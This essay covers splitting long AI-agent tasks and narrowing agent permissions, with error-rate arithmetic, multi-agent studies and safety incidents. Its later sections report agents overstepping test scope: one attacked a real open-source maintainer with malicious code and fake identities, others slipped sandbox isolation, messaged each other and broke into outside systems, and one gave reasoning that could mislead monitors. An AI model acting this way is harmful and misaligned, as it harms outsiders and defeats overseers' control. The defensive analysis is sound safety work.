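Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 10 hours, and a company divides a 10-hour task into ten one-hour pieces that must all succeed. If the hazard rate is constant, the agent completes each piece 93.3% of the time and all ten 50% of the time, so splitting doesn't change the chance of success. If the hazard rate falls during a task, as in the Weibull curve with k = 0.6, the agent completes each piece only 84% of the time and all ten 17.5% of the time, because the start of a task is the riskiest part and the agent now goes through it ten times.

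Splitting becomes useful when the company can check each piece and repeat the ones that fail. If an attempt succeeds with probability q, and a perfect check allows one retry, then

success on one piece = 1 − (1 − q)²

With q = 84%, this gives 97.4% for each piece and 77% for all ten. But the company could also check the undivided task at the end and repeat that, so the table includes both:

| | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Falling hazard (k = 0.6) |
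|---|---|---|
| Whole task, one attempt | 50% | 50% |
| Ten pieces, one attempt each | 50% | 17.5% |
| Whole task, up to two attempts | 75% | 75% |
| Ten pieces, up to two attempts each | 96% | 77% |
| Whole task, up to three attempts | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Ten pieces, up to three attempts each | 99.7% | 96% |

With a falling hazard rate and one retry, splitting the task gives a success rate only two percentage points higher than repeating the whole task. The larger benefit is that less work is wasted. Half of the undivided runs need another 10 hours of work, so the undivided task averages 15 hours, while the divided task averages less than 12. The company can use some of the time saved for a second retry, which raises the success rate to 96%.

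Real checks miss some failures. If the check catches only 80% of failures, the ten pieces with one retry succeed 58% of the time instead of 77%. If it catches less than about 69%, the company would do better to leave the task whole and not check it.

These figures assume that each piece is as hard as a typical task of its length, which may be wrong. In the earlier example, where half the tasks were easy and half were hard, the agent succeeded at about 45% of ten-hour tasks. If easy jobs split into easy pieces and hard jobs into hard ones, the agent also completes all ten one-hour pieces about 45% of the time. Treating each piece as a random one-hour task instead gives 5%, which makes splitting look harmful when in this case it isn't.

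If the hazard rate instead falls because the agent understands the problem better as it works, each restart with a fresh agent would lose some of that understanding. The 17.5% figure is therefore better treated as a sign of a possible risk than as a prediction.

The figures also hold only if failures are independent, so that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. METR found that GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of the tasks near its horizon, which suggests that failures are often not independent. If every failure recurred in this way, the divided task's chance of success would stay at 17.5% however many retries the company allowed. The company would need to try a different model, describe the piece differently, or give it to a person.

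### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) splits a task as far as it can be split. Its system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves, and MAKER made all of them correctly.

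Each call to the model covers one move. The prompt contains the rules, the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and the model returns the next move and the resulting position. The harness makes the same call several times, counts identical answers as votes, and accepts the first answer to get k votes ahead of every other. (This k is unrelated to the k in the Weibull curve.) It discards any answer that is too long or in the wrong format, without trying to repair it.

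The effect of voting is easy to calculate if each call gives the right answer with probability p and one particular wrong answer otherwise. Take any series of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. It contains w wrong votes and w + k right ones, so its probability is p^(w+k) × (1 − p)^w. Swapping every vote gives a mirror image in which the wrong answer wins, with probability (1 − p)^(w+k) × p^w. The original series is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as its mirror image, whatever w is, so these are the odds that the vote picks the right answer. Over s steps, this gives

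success = [1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k]^(−s)

For the 1,048,575 moves of the puzzle, the formula gives:

| Lead required (k) | Success if p = 99% | Success if p = 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 2 | practically 0 | 35% |
| 3 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 99% | over 99.99% |

At 99% accuracy, requiring the winning answer to lead by one more vote makes a wrong decision about 99 times rarer. The required lead therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, and a task ten times as long needs a lead at most one vote larger. The researchers used GPT-4.1-mini, a cheap OpenAI model that doesn't reason before answering. It made an error roughly once in 1,000 steps, and they set the required lead, k, to 3.

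Small pieces matter because two answers count as agreeing only if they match in full. When a model produces 1,000 moves at once, its answers are almost never entirely right, so the harness must sample a huge number of them to find any that agree. By the researchers' cost formula, with 99% accuracy per move and a target of 95% success, the puzzle costs roughly twice as much when each call covers 100 moves instead of one, and about 17,000 times as much when each call covers 1,000.

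The rule for discarding answers mattered mainly for errors that recur on the same step. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, often because the model had become confused and was repeating the same arguments. These answers were too rare to change the average error rate much. But with a lenient rule, the first two votes on a step were both wrong far more often than they would have been if errors were independent, and the strict rule made this less common.

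It didn't remove them all. Step 10,241 took 18 votes, more than any other. The prompt listed each stack of disks from bottom to top, and on this step the model often mistook the bottom disk of one stack for the top one. In the published examples, it then made the same illegal move but recorded the resulting position in two different ways. Votes had to match exactly, so the wrong votes were split between two answers, and the right answer eventually won.

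### What MAKER was given

Meyerson and colleagues split the task and supplied the strategy themselves, so the model only had to carry it out. Under the prompt's two rules, the model moves the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the last move did not involve that disk, and otherwise makes the only legal move that does not involve it. The researchers acknowledge that a short program could do the same. They wanted to find out whether a model can follow clear instructions a million times, and they leave open how a system would find a good way to split an unfamiliar task.

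The researchers knew the right answer to every step, so they could also test models on random samples of moves, then choose the cheapest suitable one and set k before the full run. An accounts department would have to check a sample of invoices by hand to do this. It would also have trouble counting votes on descriptions of a discrepancy, because two correct descriptions rarely use the same words, but it could count votes if the answers were limited to "match" or "no match".

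In a preliminary experiment, the researchers let agents propose how to split a problem and vote on the proposals. With enough votes, the system multiplied pairs of five-digit numbers perfectly and pairs of six-digit numbers with 95% accuracy. This is a first step toward agents planning how to split tasks, but the problems were small and had exact answers.

Voting also requires the right answer to be the most popular one at every step. Suppose that on some step the right answer gets 40% of the votes and one wrong answer gets 60%. Voting then selects the right answer 23% of the time if the winner must lead by 3 votes, and only 2% of the time if it must lead by 10, so extra votes make the result worse.

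The hard positions that Pushkin and Abbé found in Checkers Jumping are steps of this kind. Voting raised the share of these puzzles solved from 14% to 76% with 11 pieces a row, but only from 0% to 16% with 12. In Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, however, o4-mini's error rate did not exceed 8% on any step.

Most of the errors came from copying the board. The model picked the right piece to move but dropped or added a piece when it wrote out a long row of identical ones. In Towers of Hanoi, every disk has its own number, which makes copying easier. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the pieces or the squares, though they didn't test this. A company that splits a task may therefore gain as much from how it writes down each subtask as from how small it makes them. For invoices, the equivalent would be an ID on every row.

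Different models had trouble with largely different steps, so a vote among several models might succeed where a vote among copies of one model fails. Larger pieces sometimes worked better than the smallest ones. GPT-5.2 did better on the harder puzzles when it could make any number of moves before a restart, because it sometimes got through a hard step after starting from an easy one.

### Where several agents beat one

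Most companies that split a task give parts of it to several agents, each with its own loop, rather than reducing it to single steps. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares this with using a single agent. The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, in 260 combinations of model, task set and arrangement of agents. They gave every arrangement the same tools and instructions and matched the total amount of reasoning, so a team had to divide it among its members.

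There were four kinds of team. Independent agents worked alone, and software joined their outputs without comparing them. In a centralized team, a coordinator assigned the work and checked the results. In a decentralized team, the agents debated with one another as equals. A hybrid team had a coordinator and also let the agents talk among themselves. These are the average success rates for one agent and two of the teams:

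| Tasks | One agent | Independent agents | Team with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Software repairs | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% |

Teams were much better than single agents at financial analysis and much worse at planning. On other tasks, the differences were mostly small. The decentralized team did best in office tasks (66%) and web research (35%). Averaged over all results, using a team lowered success by 0.3%.

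The run records suggest why. In financial analysis, one agent could read news and regulatory material, another company filings, and a third could look at operations. A single agent reading the same sources in turn ran out of room to examine each properly. In Minecraft, crafting a diorite wall takes three actions: looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting. The coordinator assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third. Only the crafting agent's work was necessary, since looking up the recipe took one action and every agent could already see the inventory.

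The equal token budget is fair to the single agent, but it puts the teams at a disadvantage because messages between agents use up much of it. A centralized team took 28 turns on average and a hybrid team 44, compared with 7 for one agent. The budget was also very small, averaging 4,800 tokens per attempt. Companies usually split a long job because it doesn't fit in one context, and the study didn't test that situation.

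Kim and colleagues propose a rule of thumb that adding agents tends not to help when a single agent already succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The rule correctly predicted the outcome in 15 of 16 pairings of a model with either software repairs or command-line tasks. The paper calls this its most robust finding, but the statistical evidence is weaker than that suggests. The strictest analysis clearly supported the finding that teams score higher where a single agent scores higher, but not the finding that adding agents helps less in those cases. Office tasks are also an exception to the rule, because the decentralized team improved on a single agent that already scored 63%.

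### How errors grow in a team

The researchers used the tokens in the records to estimate how much extra work arises from failures between agents, a measure they call "error amplification". With a single agent counted as 1, the estimate was 17.2 for independent agents, 7.8 for decentralized teams, 5.1 for hybrid teams and 4.4 for teams with a coordinator. The figure of 17.2 does not mean that independent agents made 17 times as many mistakes.

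The effect on failure rates was far smaller. Across all tasks, a single agent failed 53% of the time and independent agents failed 63% of the time, or 1.2 times as often. The amplification figure also did not predict success once the researchers controlled for the teams' other features.

The ranking is still informative. No one compared the independent agents' answers, so each error went straight into the result. A coordinator that checked the work reduced several kinds of error, especially failures to use earlier information, which occurred in 8% of cases with a coordinator and 24% with independent agents. More communication did not necessarily help, since misunderstood messages and conflicting assignments affected 12% of cases in hybrid teams but 2% in centralized ones.

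A coordinator that checks other agents' work serves the same purpose as the check in the ten-hour example. But it is also a model, so it can miss the same errors they do.

### Which tasks can be split

METR contrasts two kinds of long work. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems can go to a thousand agents, because none of them depends on the answer to another. Debugging a complex system is harder to split up, because each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

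A task can be split even when each step depends on the earlier ones, as long as someone can write down, briefly and completely, what the next piece needs. Every move in Towers of Hanoi depends on all the moves before it, but MAKER could give each move to a fresh call because the position of the 20 disks captures everything that matters about the earlier moves. In debugging, the equivalent summary would have to include the failed fixes, why they failed and the suspicions they raised.

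By this test, most of the invoice task splits well, because each verdict depends only on the records for one invoice. No agent needs to keep a running total, since each can return one amount and ordinary software can add the 200 amounts without error. A wrong amount would still make the total wrong, but a bookkeeper could trace the error to a single row.

Finding duplicates can't be split this way, because if two agents each see one invoice from a duplicate pair, each will approve the one it sees. Someone has to foresee the problem and add a step that compares delivery numbers across all 200 invoices. An agent that read every invoice might notice the duplicate without being told to look for it, although context rot makes that less likely.

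The pieces also have to be checkable separately, or splitting the task loses most of its value. Automated tests can check a single function, and a bookkeeper can compare a verdict on one invoice with the invoice itself. A single paragraph of a legal argument is much harder to judge before the rest is written.

### Failures where the pieces meet

Splitting a task can produce a wrong overall result even when each piece is done correctly. If one agent records invoice amounts with sales tax and another without, both spreadsheets look fine but the combined total is meaningless. Agents can also miss relevant details when they aren't told the purpose of the work. An agent told only to "extract the amount from each invoice", and not that the goal is to find double billing, has no reason to note the delivery number.

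Such failures seem to be common. In 2025 Cemri and colleagues analysed failures in seven popular systems for running several agents. Albayaydh and colleagues cite a breakdown of these failures in which about 42% came from how people had specified the task or the agents' roles, and about 37% from agents working at cross purposes. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) summarizes the same study of more than 1,600 runs as showing that 79% of failures arise from specification and coordination rather than the limits of the model. But a vague specification can also mislead a single agent, so splitting the task didn't cause all of these failures.

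Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CooperBench*, tested more directly whether splitting a task hurts performance. They wrote 652 tasks that each ask for two compatible features in the same software. Either one agent writes both features, or two agents write one each on separate machines and exchange messages as they work. Software then merges the two sets of changes and runs the tests for both features.

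Pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent building both features. In a smaller, 46-task experiment, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each extra agent brought an extra feature, as in the main test, the added work explains part of this decline. It wouldn't explain all of it, because an 83% chance of success on each feature would give overall success rates of 69% for two features, 57% for three and 47% for four.

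The agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages. The messages reduced conflicts over who edits which lines but didn't significantly improve success. In one case, two agents agreed on exact line ranges but never discussed what values their code should use. Plans helped more than questions. When an agent sent a plan in its first message, the merged changes conflicted 29% of the time, compared with 52% otherwise.

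The researchers read 50 failed runs to find the causes. In 42%, an agent had been told what its partner was doing but acted as if it had not. In 32%, an agent did not do what it had said it would do. One agent said it would add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that it had, but the merged code did not contain the check. Its partner could not see the first agent's machine and had relied on the report. In the remaining 26%, communication broke down, for example when an agent did not answer a direct question.

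Letting a partner inspect the code would prevent some of these failures. A fixed rule about what each piece must return would also prevent some, since software can check that rule when the pieces are combined.

### Pieces that pass alone and fail together

Automatic tests on each piece can miss these problems. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives the example of a shop's price database. One agent speeds up the software by having it keep a copy of each price it looks up, and changes the existing update function to delete the copy whenever a price changes. Another agent, working at the same time, adds a function that updates many prices at once. This function changes the database but doesn't delete the copies, because they didn't exist when the second agent started. Both changes pass their tests and merge without a conflict. But when someone uses the new function to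 lower a copied price from 100 to 80, the shop goes on charging 100.

To measure such failures, Xia and colleagues counted only tests that passed with each change alone but failed with both together. They built 36 tasks from real functions in Django, a widely used web framework. In each task, a script changed a function, for instance by renaming it, while GPT-5.5 wrote code that used the old version. The combined code failed in 105 of 108 runs.

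The researchers then gave the model a short message describing the other change, and 82% of the runs succeeded. The message was accurate and complete because the researchers generated it from the finished change, but agents that are still working may not know what information their partners need.

The 97% failure rate is a poor guide to ordinary work, because the tasks were designed to cause failures. The researchers also tested 417 pairs of changes that Django's developers had made, and found such a failure in only one of 834 runs. That rate is probably too low, because people had already reviewed these changes and may have made them compatible. The true rate for agents working in parallel lies somewhere between the two, and measuring it would require records of their work from before anyone repaired it.

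An early version of the grading showed many more failures in the real pairs. The researchers tested each change alone only on its own task but tested the combined changes on both tasks, so a change that broke the other task by itself looked like a coordination failure. Other comparisons of teams with single agents could easily contain the same mistake.

Doing the pieces one after another avoids much of this, because the second agent can read what the first has changed. The company loses the time it hoped to save by working in parallel, but the contexts stay short and it can still check each piece.

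### Teams of hundreds

Some companies have run far larger teams of agents. In January 2026 Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reported that hundreds of agents had built a web browser from scratch in about a week, writing more than a million lines of code in 1,000 files. According to Fortune (2026), a custom software layer directed the agents and kept them from "descending into chaos".

The way Cursor organized its agents affected how well they worked. According to ZenML's *Scaling Multi-Agent Autonomous Coding Systems* (2026), Cursor first let agents of equal standing coordinate among themselves. They held one another up by locking shared files and avoided risky changes. Cursor then switched to a hierarchy, which Willison outlines in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026). Planners and sub-planners create tasks, workers carry them out, and a judge decides at the end of each cycle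 whether the project is complete. The workers don't have to negotiate with one another, which the pairs in CooperBench did badly.

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) argues that designers of such teams should borrow from distributed computing, the study of how multiple computers work together on one job. That field already deals with overwritten work, duplicated work and conflicting decisions. Locks are one of its standard remedies, but Cursor's experience suggests that copying them isn't enough.

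Cursor's results show that a large team can keep making progress on a big project for days. They don't show how reliable the product is, because a count of lines measures only output, and Cursor reported no comparison with a smaller team given the same budget. Cursor said that hundreds of workers had saved changes to the same copy of the code with few conflicts, but the price example shows that problems can occur without any conflict.

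Another Cursor project switched the company's own code from one framework to another. It took more than three weeks, adding 266,000 lines and removing 193,000. The result passed automatic tests and early checks, but Cursor said it still needed careful review.

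## Limiting an agent's task and permissions as a safety measure

Narrowing an agent's scope can mean splitting its task into smaller ones or restricting its permissions. Smaller tasks may fail less often because each has fewer dependent steps and a smaller context. Restricting permissions, for instance by letting an invoice agent propose payments but not release them, doesn't make the agent more accurate, but it limits the damage when the agent fails.

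A simple formula separates the two effects:

expected loss = number of actions × error rate × average loss per error

Suppose the agent releases 200 payments, 0.5% of them are wrong, and each wrong payment costs the company €14,000, roughly the loss from paying €15,400 on a €1,540 invoice. The expected loss is then €14,000 per batch. Dividing the invoices among ten agents lowers this only if the shorter runs have a lower error rate, because the company still makes 200 payments. If software instead blocks any payment above €5,000 and sends it to the bookkeeper, the expected loss from payments the agent makes alone is at most €5,000 per batch at the same error rate.

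The company can also be more certain of the cap than of the error rate, because it sets the cap itself but has to estimate the error rate from test runs, which may not resemble next month's invoices.

### What the limits look like

The oldest of these measures is least privilege, a rule from computer security that a program should have only the access its task needs. For the invoice agent, it might mean this:

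| System | Access the task needs | Access to withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices, purchase orders, delivery records | Read | Edit or delete |
| Ledger | Read | Change entries |
| Spreadsheet | Write verdicts in the December sheet | Change earlier months |
| Email | Write to the warehouse | Write to anyone else |
| Payments | Put a payment in a queue | Release it, or change a supplier's bank details |

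Every item in the last column would be useful at some point. For example, an agent with permission to edit the ledger could correct a typing error and save the bookkeeper a minute. But it would hold that permission for all 1,000 steps to use it in one or two.

Spending limits need a total as well as a maximum for each payment, since an agent could otherwise make many small wrong payments. With limits of €5,000 per payment and €50,000 per day, the agent can lose at most €50,000 in a day. A time limit ends runs in which the agent is stuck repeating itself. It can also cancel the agent's access when the batch is due to be finished, so that a forgotten session can't make payments later.

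Some actions can be made reversible. The harness can save a new version of the spreadsheet after each edit instead of overwriting the old one, and the bank can hold payments until the next morning. An email can't be taken back, so sending one deserves a stricter limit than editing a spreadsheet. Reversibility helps only if someone notices the mistake in time. Laban and colleagues found that the best models damaged documents mostly by altering content, which is hard to spot, so a bookkeeper may not realize she needs to restore a backup.

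Ordinary software should enforce these limits wherever it can. An instruction in the context, such as "never pay without a purchase order", may disappear in a summary or lose its influence as the context grows. A payment system that rejects any payment without a matching order applies the rule to invoice 151 as it did to invoice 1. However, software can enforce only rules it can check. It can compare a payment with the amount on the order, but it can't apply an instruction to "query anything unusual", which has to stay in the prompt or be handled by a person.

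### How much checking helps

Checkpoints are planned stops at which a person or a program reviews the work before the agent continues. Their value depends heavily on how many errors the reviewer catches. If the agent makes n changes with error rate e, and a check catches and corrects a share c of the errors, then

chance that at least one error remains = 1 − (1 − e × (1 − c))^n

For 200 changes at an error rate of 0.5%, with independent errors, this gives:

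| Share of errors caught | Chance that at least one remains |
|---|---|
| None | 63% |
| 50% | 39% |
| 90% | 10% |
| 99% | 1% |

A careful reviewer who catches 90% of the errors helps a lot, but a tired one who catches half still leaves an error in about two out of five batches. The bookkeeper is likely to get tired, because only about one change in 200 is wrong and more than a third of the batches contain no errors.

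She doesn't have to catch 90% of the errors alone. If software compares each amount with the purchase order and catches 80% of the errors, and she catches half of the rest, together they catch 90%. This works only if the errors the software misses are not also the hardest for her to see. A payment recorded under the wrong supplier could easily get past the software and also be hard for her to spot.

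More frequent checks can limit how far an error carries forward. Suppose that partway through the batch, the agent starts including sales tax in the amounts it records, although the ledger excludes it. If the only check comes after all 200 changes, the mistake affects about 100 later changes on average and 199 at worst. With a check after every 20 changes, it affects about 10 on average and 19 at worst, if the next check catches it. If the reviewer misses it, the agent repeats the mistake in the next 20.

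### Bounded services and current company rules

The idea of making AI safer by limiting its tasks is older than today's agents. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that people could get the capabilities of very advanced AI from a large collection of AI services instead of a single agent with open-ended goals. Each service would do a bounded task with bounded time and resources. For example, a service that designs bridges does not need to order steel.

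Drexler expected developers to build many of these services for particular tasks. Instead, one general model now checks invoices and writes software. Because the model's own abilities do little to limit what it can do, the assignment and the harness have to set the remaining limits.

Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models, from September 2026, requires a model that reaches such a bound to fail the task rather than work around the rules. In the invoice task, "no purchase order found" therefore has to count as an acceptable result. If the company tells the agent that every invoice must be matched, the agent can finish only by inventing a match when it finds no purchase order.

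OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the company's current approach. OpenAI divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. The Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞 summarizes the measures in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). In the research stage, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not think alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) can yet prevent harm on its own. Three barriers separate the models from the internet: a sandbox that restricts what the model can access, a virtual machine around it, and a block at the edge of the network.

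*OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's frontier models now train on a cached copy of the web instead of the live internet. This is a good example of least privilege, since a model learning to search needs to read pages but doesn't need to send anything to the sites.

When OpenAI's staff start using a model in their work, it gains access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, source code and internal systems. OpenAI itself describes this as a large change in risk, 日本時事新聞 reports. The company therefore limits models most tightly before it has tested them, and relies more on their behaviour afterwards. This is sensible, but it doesn't ensure that each task gets only the access it needs; an agent that fixes one function in a program, for example, has no obvious use for Slack.

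### What the UK incident shows about permissions

In July 2026, an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, showed how much permissions can matter. AISI had given seven models a cybersecurity exercise, run 122 times, in which an agent attacks a simulated network and tries to retrieve a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the testers left internet access on so that the agents could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. They also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity.

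In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organizations unrelated to the exercise. In the most serious sequence, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public open-source project and created fake identities to press a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

The agents used access that the testers had given them. They did not break out of the sandbox, and AISI saw none of them try. If they had been able to reach only the simulated network, the same attempts would have affected nobody. The exercise required downloads but not new accounts or messages to strangers, so the testers could also have allowed downloads from a list of approved sites and blocked everything else. Without such a barrier, the outcome in several cases depended on the vigilance of people outside the test, as AISI acknowledges.

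Open internet access made it possible for the agents to harm outsiders, but how often they attempted it depended largely on the model. All seven models did the same exercise with the internet open. Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the exercise in nine of its 43 runs, a count that Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) repeats. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35 runs, and the other five models did so in none of their 44 combined runs.

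The testers' task setup probably contributed too. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the task within the intended limits, and AISI suspects that nearly impossible tasks make models more likely to break such limits. But agents also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed, so a well-specified task would have prevented only some of the violations.

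### Whether a written prohibition would have been enough

Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because the instruction had seemed unnecessary for models with alignment training. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested how more information would have affected the model's behaviour. They summarised the original run up to just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, edited the summary, and let the model continue from there for up to 50 turns, with a simulator in place of the internet.

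The edits suggested that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise, or that the model was on the real internet. Even with 16 of these edits, the model continued the attack in every sample. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", which stopped most of the attacks, but the model still continued in 3 of 25 samples.

That is 12%, although with so few samples the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. A prohibition might also work better in the system message, where operators usually put such rules, than in a summary. But even a 3% rate would be too high for a company if the prohibited action were a payment to an unknown account. A written rule is worth having because it takes almost no effort to add and works most of the time, but it doesn't replace blocking the action.

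AISI (2026) reached a similar conclusion about its own tests, that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. It paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after the incident. By 1 October it had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs its tests, and it could resume most of its work (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). Testers now have to justify internet access each time instead of getting it by default. The Australian government's cyber security site also carries guidance on *Securing AI testing environments*.

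### Field evidence

There is little field evidence that agents with narrow permissions have fewer incidents. AISI says it already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations, and the incident happened in the one with open access. This is consistent with narrow permissions reducing incidents, but the other evaluations also involved different tasks. When AISI published its report, it was still auditing past tests for similar behaviour it might have missed.

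The published accounts from AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI describe individual incidents. They don't include how many agents ran with narrow or wide permissions or how often each kind caused trouble, so they can't be used to calculate an incident rate for either. Even with those figures, the rates would be hard to compare, because a company will tend to give wide access to its best agents and for its hardest jobs, and either could affect the number of incidents. A fairer comparison would randomly assign the same tasks to agents with narrow and wide permissions in a copy of a company's systems. It would need to measure the damage from each incident as well as the number of incidents, because less damage is the main benefit that narrow permissions should bring.

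The case for narrow permissions rests mostly on reasoning. That reasoning is strong when software blocks an action completely, since an agent with no route to the payment system can't pay anyone. It is weaker for permissions as companies actually set them, because they may allow more than the company intended.

### Gaps in the limits, and the stop command

OpenAI has had two incidents of this kind. In July its models got around their isolation during an internal cyber evaluation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI had let the models use an internal service for fetching software packages. According to 日本時事新聞, the models also used it to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet. Permission to fetch packages would have looked narrow on a list. To apply least privilege, a company has to know what each permission makes possible, which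 its name doesn't always make clear.

The second incident, on 20 September, also tested the stop command. An agent in training found a gap in the sandbox's network filtering and sent questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and that a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. A month earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* had described a rule that pauses work if nobody clears an alert within 30 minutes.

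OpenAI has since introduced Control Room, a central system for stopping its research models. OpenAI's *Control Room* says that the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. It acts on the computers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. If the system fails, the models' output also stops, which is safer than letting it continue. The delay occurs because those computers keep a temporary copy of their permission to run and take a while to check for a new one. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

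The improvement is large: an agent that acts every five seconds would take about 1,800 actions in two and a half hours but only seven in 35 seconds. However, the 35 seconds begin when someone decides to stop the agent. In September, about 15 minutes passed between the agent's first successful question and someone acknowledging the alert, enough time for 180 actions at that rate. A faster stop command doesn't shorten that delay. For actions that can't be undone, the company needs a limit that applies before the agent acts.

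Stopping the model also doesn't stop processes it has already started. If the invoice agent has scheduled 30 payments for Friday, the bank will still make them unless the stop command also cancels them.

American politicians want to make stop commands compulsory. A bill in the House of Representatives would let the Homeland Security secretary order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system, and California's governor has told officials to advance a kill switch for the most advanced models. Experts cited by Stan doubt that a switch is enough, because large models run in data centres around the world that are designed to have no single point of failure, and one company may not control them all. A business that only uses an agent has an easier problem, because it can cancel the agent's password for the payment system even though it can't shut down the model.

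### Objections

Approval fatigue is the most practical objection. If the invoice agent needs permission for each of its 1,000 steps and the bookkeeper takes ten seconds per request, she will spend nearly three hours clicking "approve" and will probably stop reading the requests long before the end. Experienced Claude Code users skip such approvals about twice as often as new users.

Asking for approval less often gives a reviewer more time to check each request. Reading a file needs no approval, and software can clear payments that match both the purchase order and the delivery record. If that leaves 20 payments, the reviewer can spend five minutes on each and finish in under two hours. OpenAI takes a similar approach with staff who use its coding agent. As a rule, they must use a tool called Auto-Review, which assesses actions that look risky and sends them back to the user, according to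 日本時事新聞. The drawback is that nobody checks what the screening wrongly lets through.

Narrow tasks can also leave an agent unable to judge what its work is for. An agent that sees one invoice can't spot a duplicate, and an agent asked only to update a bank account number can't tell whether the request is part of a fraud. Stating the purpose in the assignment helps and takes few tokens. A person, a coordinating agent or ordinary software with access to the whole task still has to check the combined result. A malicious user can also divide a harmful project into requests that each look harmless, so limits on single tasks can't replace oversight of the whole project.

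However, the UK follow-up suggests that broad context doesn't guarantee good judgment either. Mythos 5 had a summary of its whole run and still attacked. Järviniemi and colleagues compared seven models in these simulations. Six of them frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, they said that attacking would harm real people. When the question was just whether the maintainer was real, the gap between the models' answers and their actions was clear for only three.

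If models judge an action better when asked about it than in the middle of a task, a harness could send any proposed action that can't be undone to a separate model run to check whether it is within scope. That run would need enough relevant facts to judge the action well. Mythos 5 needed about four added pieces of evidence before it classified the attack as harmful and out of scope more than half the time. The researchers did not test this safeguard, so its value is unknown.

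Limiting an agent's task and permissions doesn't correct a wrong goal. For example, an agent whose goal has drifted to clearing its queue may look for a way around a payment cap on every run, and a long task gives it more time to find one. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the persistence that helps long-running models solve hard problems also gives them more opportunities to take unwanted actions. OpenAI paused internal access to one such model after seeing failures that its earlier tests had not covered. It improved the model's alignment and began monitoring whole runs before restoring limited access.

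This objection is correct, but it is a reason to combine limits with better training rather than abandon them. Nobody can yet verify a model's aims well enough to rely on them alone, and a model's stated reasoning can mislead a monitor. Mythos 5 often justified its attack by claiming that the maintainer was simulated. As evidence, it cited a file of instructions for AI coding tools in the project, though many human programmers use such tools. A monitor that accepted this reasoning would have let the attack continue, whereas a blocked connection would have stopped it whatever the model had concluded. An agent's aims matter more as its permissions grow. An agent that can only fill in a spreadsheet can do little harm even with a bad aim, but one that can also change source code and write to customers can do much more.

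Finally, competition rewards companies that delegate widely. A business that lets its agent release payments needs fewer bookkeepers than a rival that checks each payment. AI developers face the same pressure on a larger scale. In what OpenAI describes as an unusually large research setup, it used 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. Nobody could approve the actions of so many agents one by one. Safeguards also cost money. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

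Companies face less competitive pressure to remove limits that barely affect an agent's work. An invoice agent doesn't need to browse the web or edit last year's ledger, so a company has no competitive reason to allow either. Limits on payments take up time that the agent was supposed to save, so companies are most likely to give those up. A law could prevent this only if it also bound their competitors. The American proposals described above concern emergency shutdown and would still let a company decide what its invoice agent may pay.
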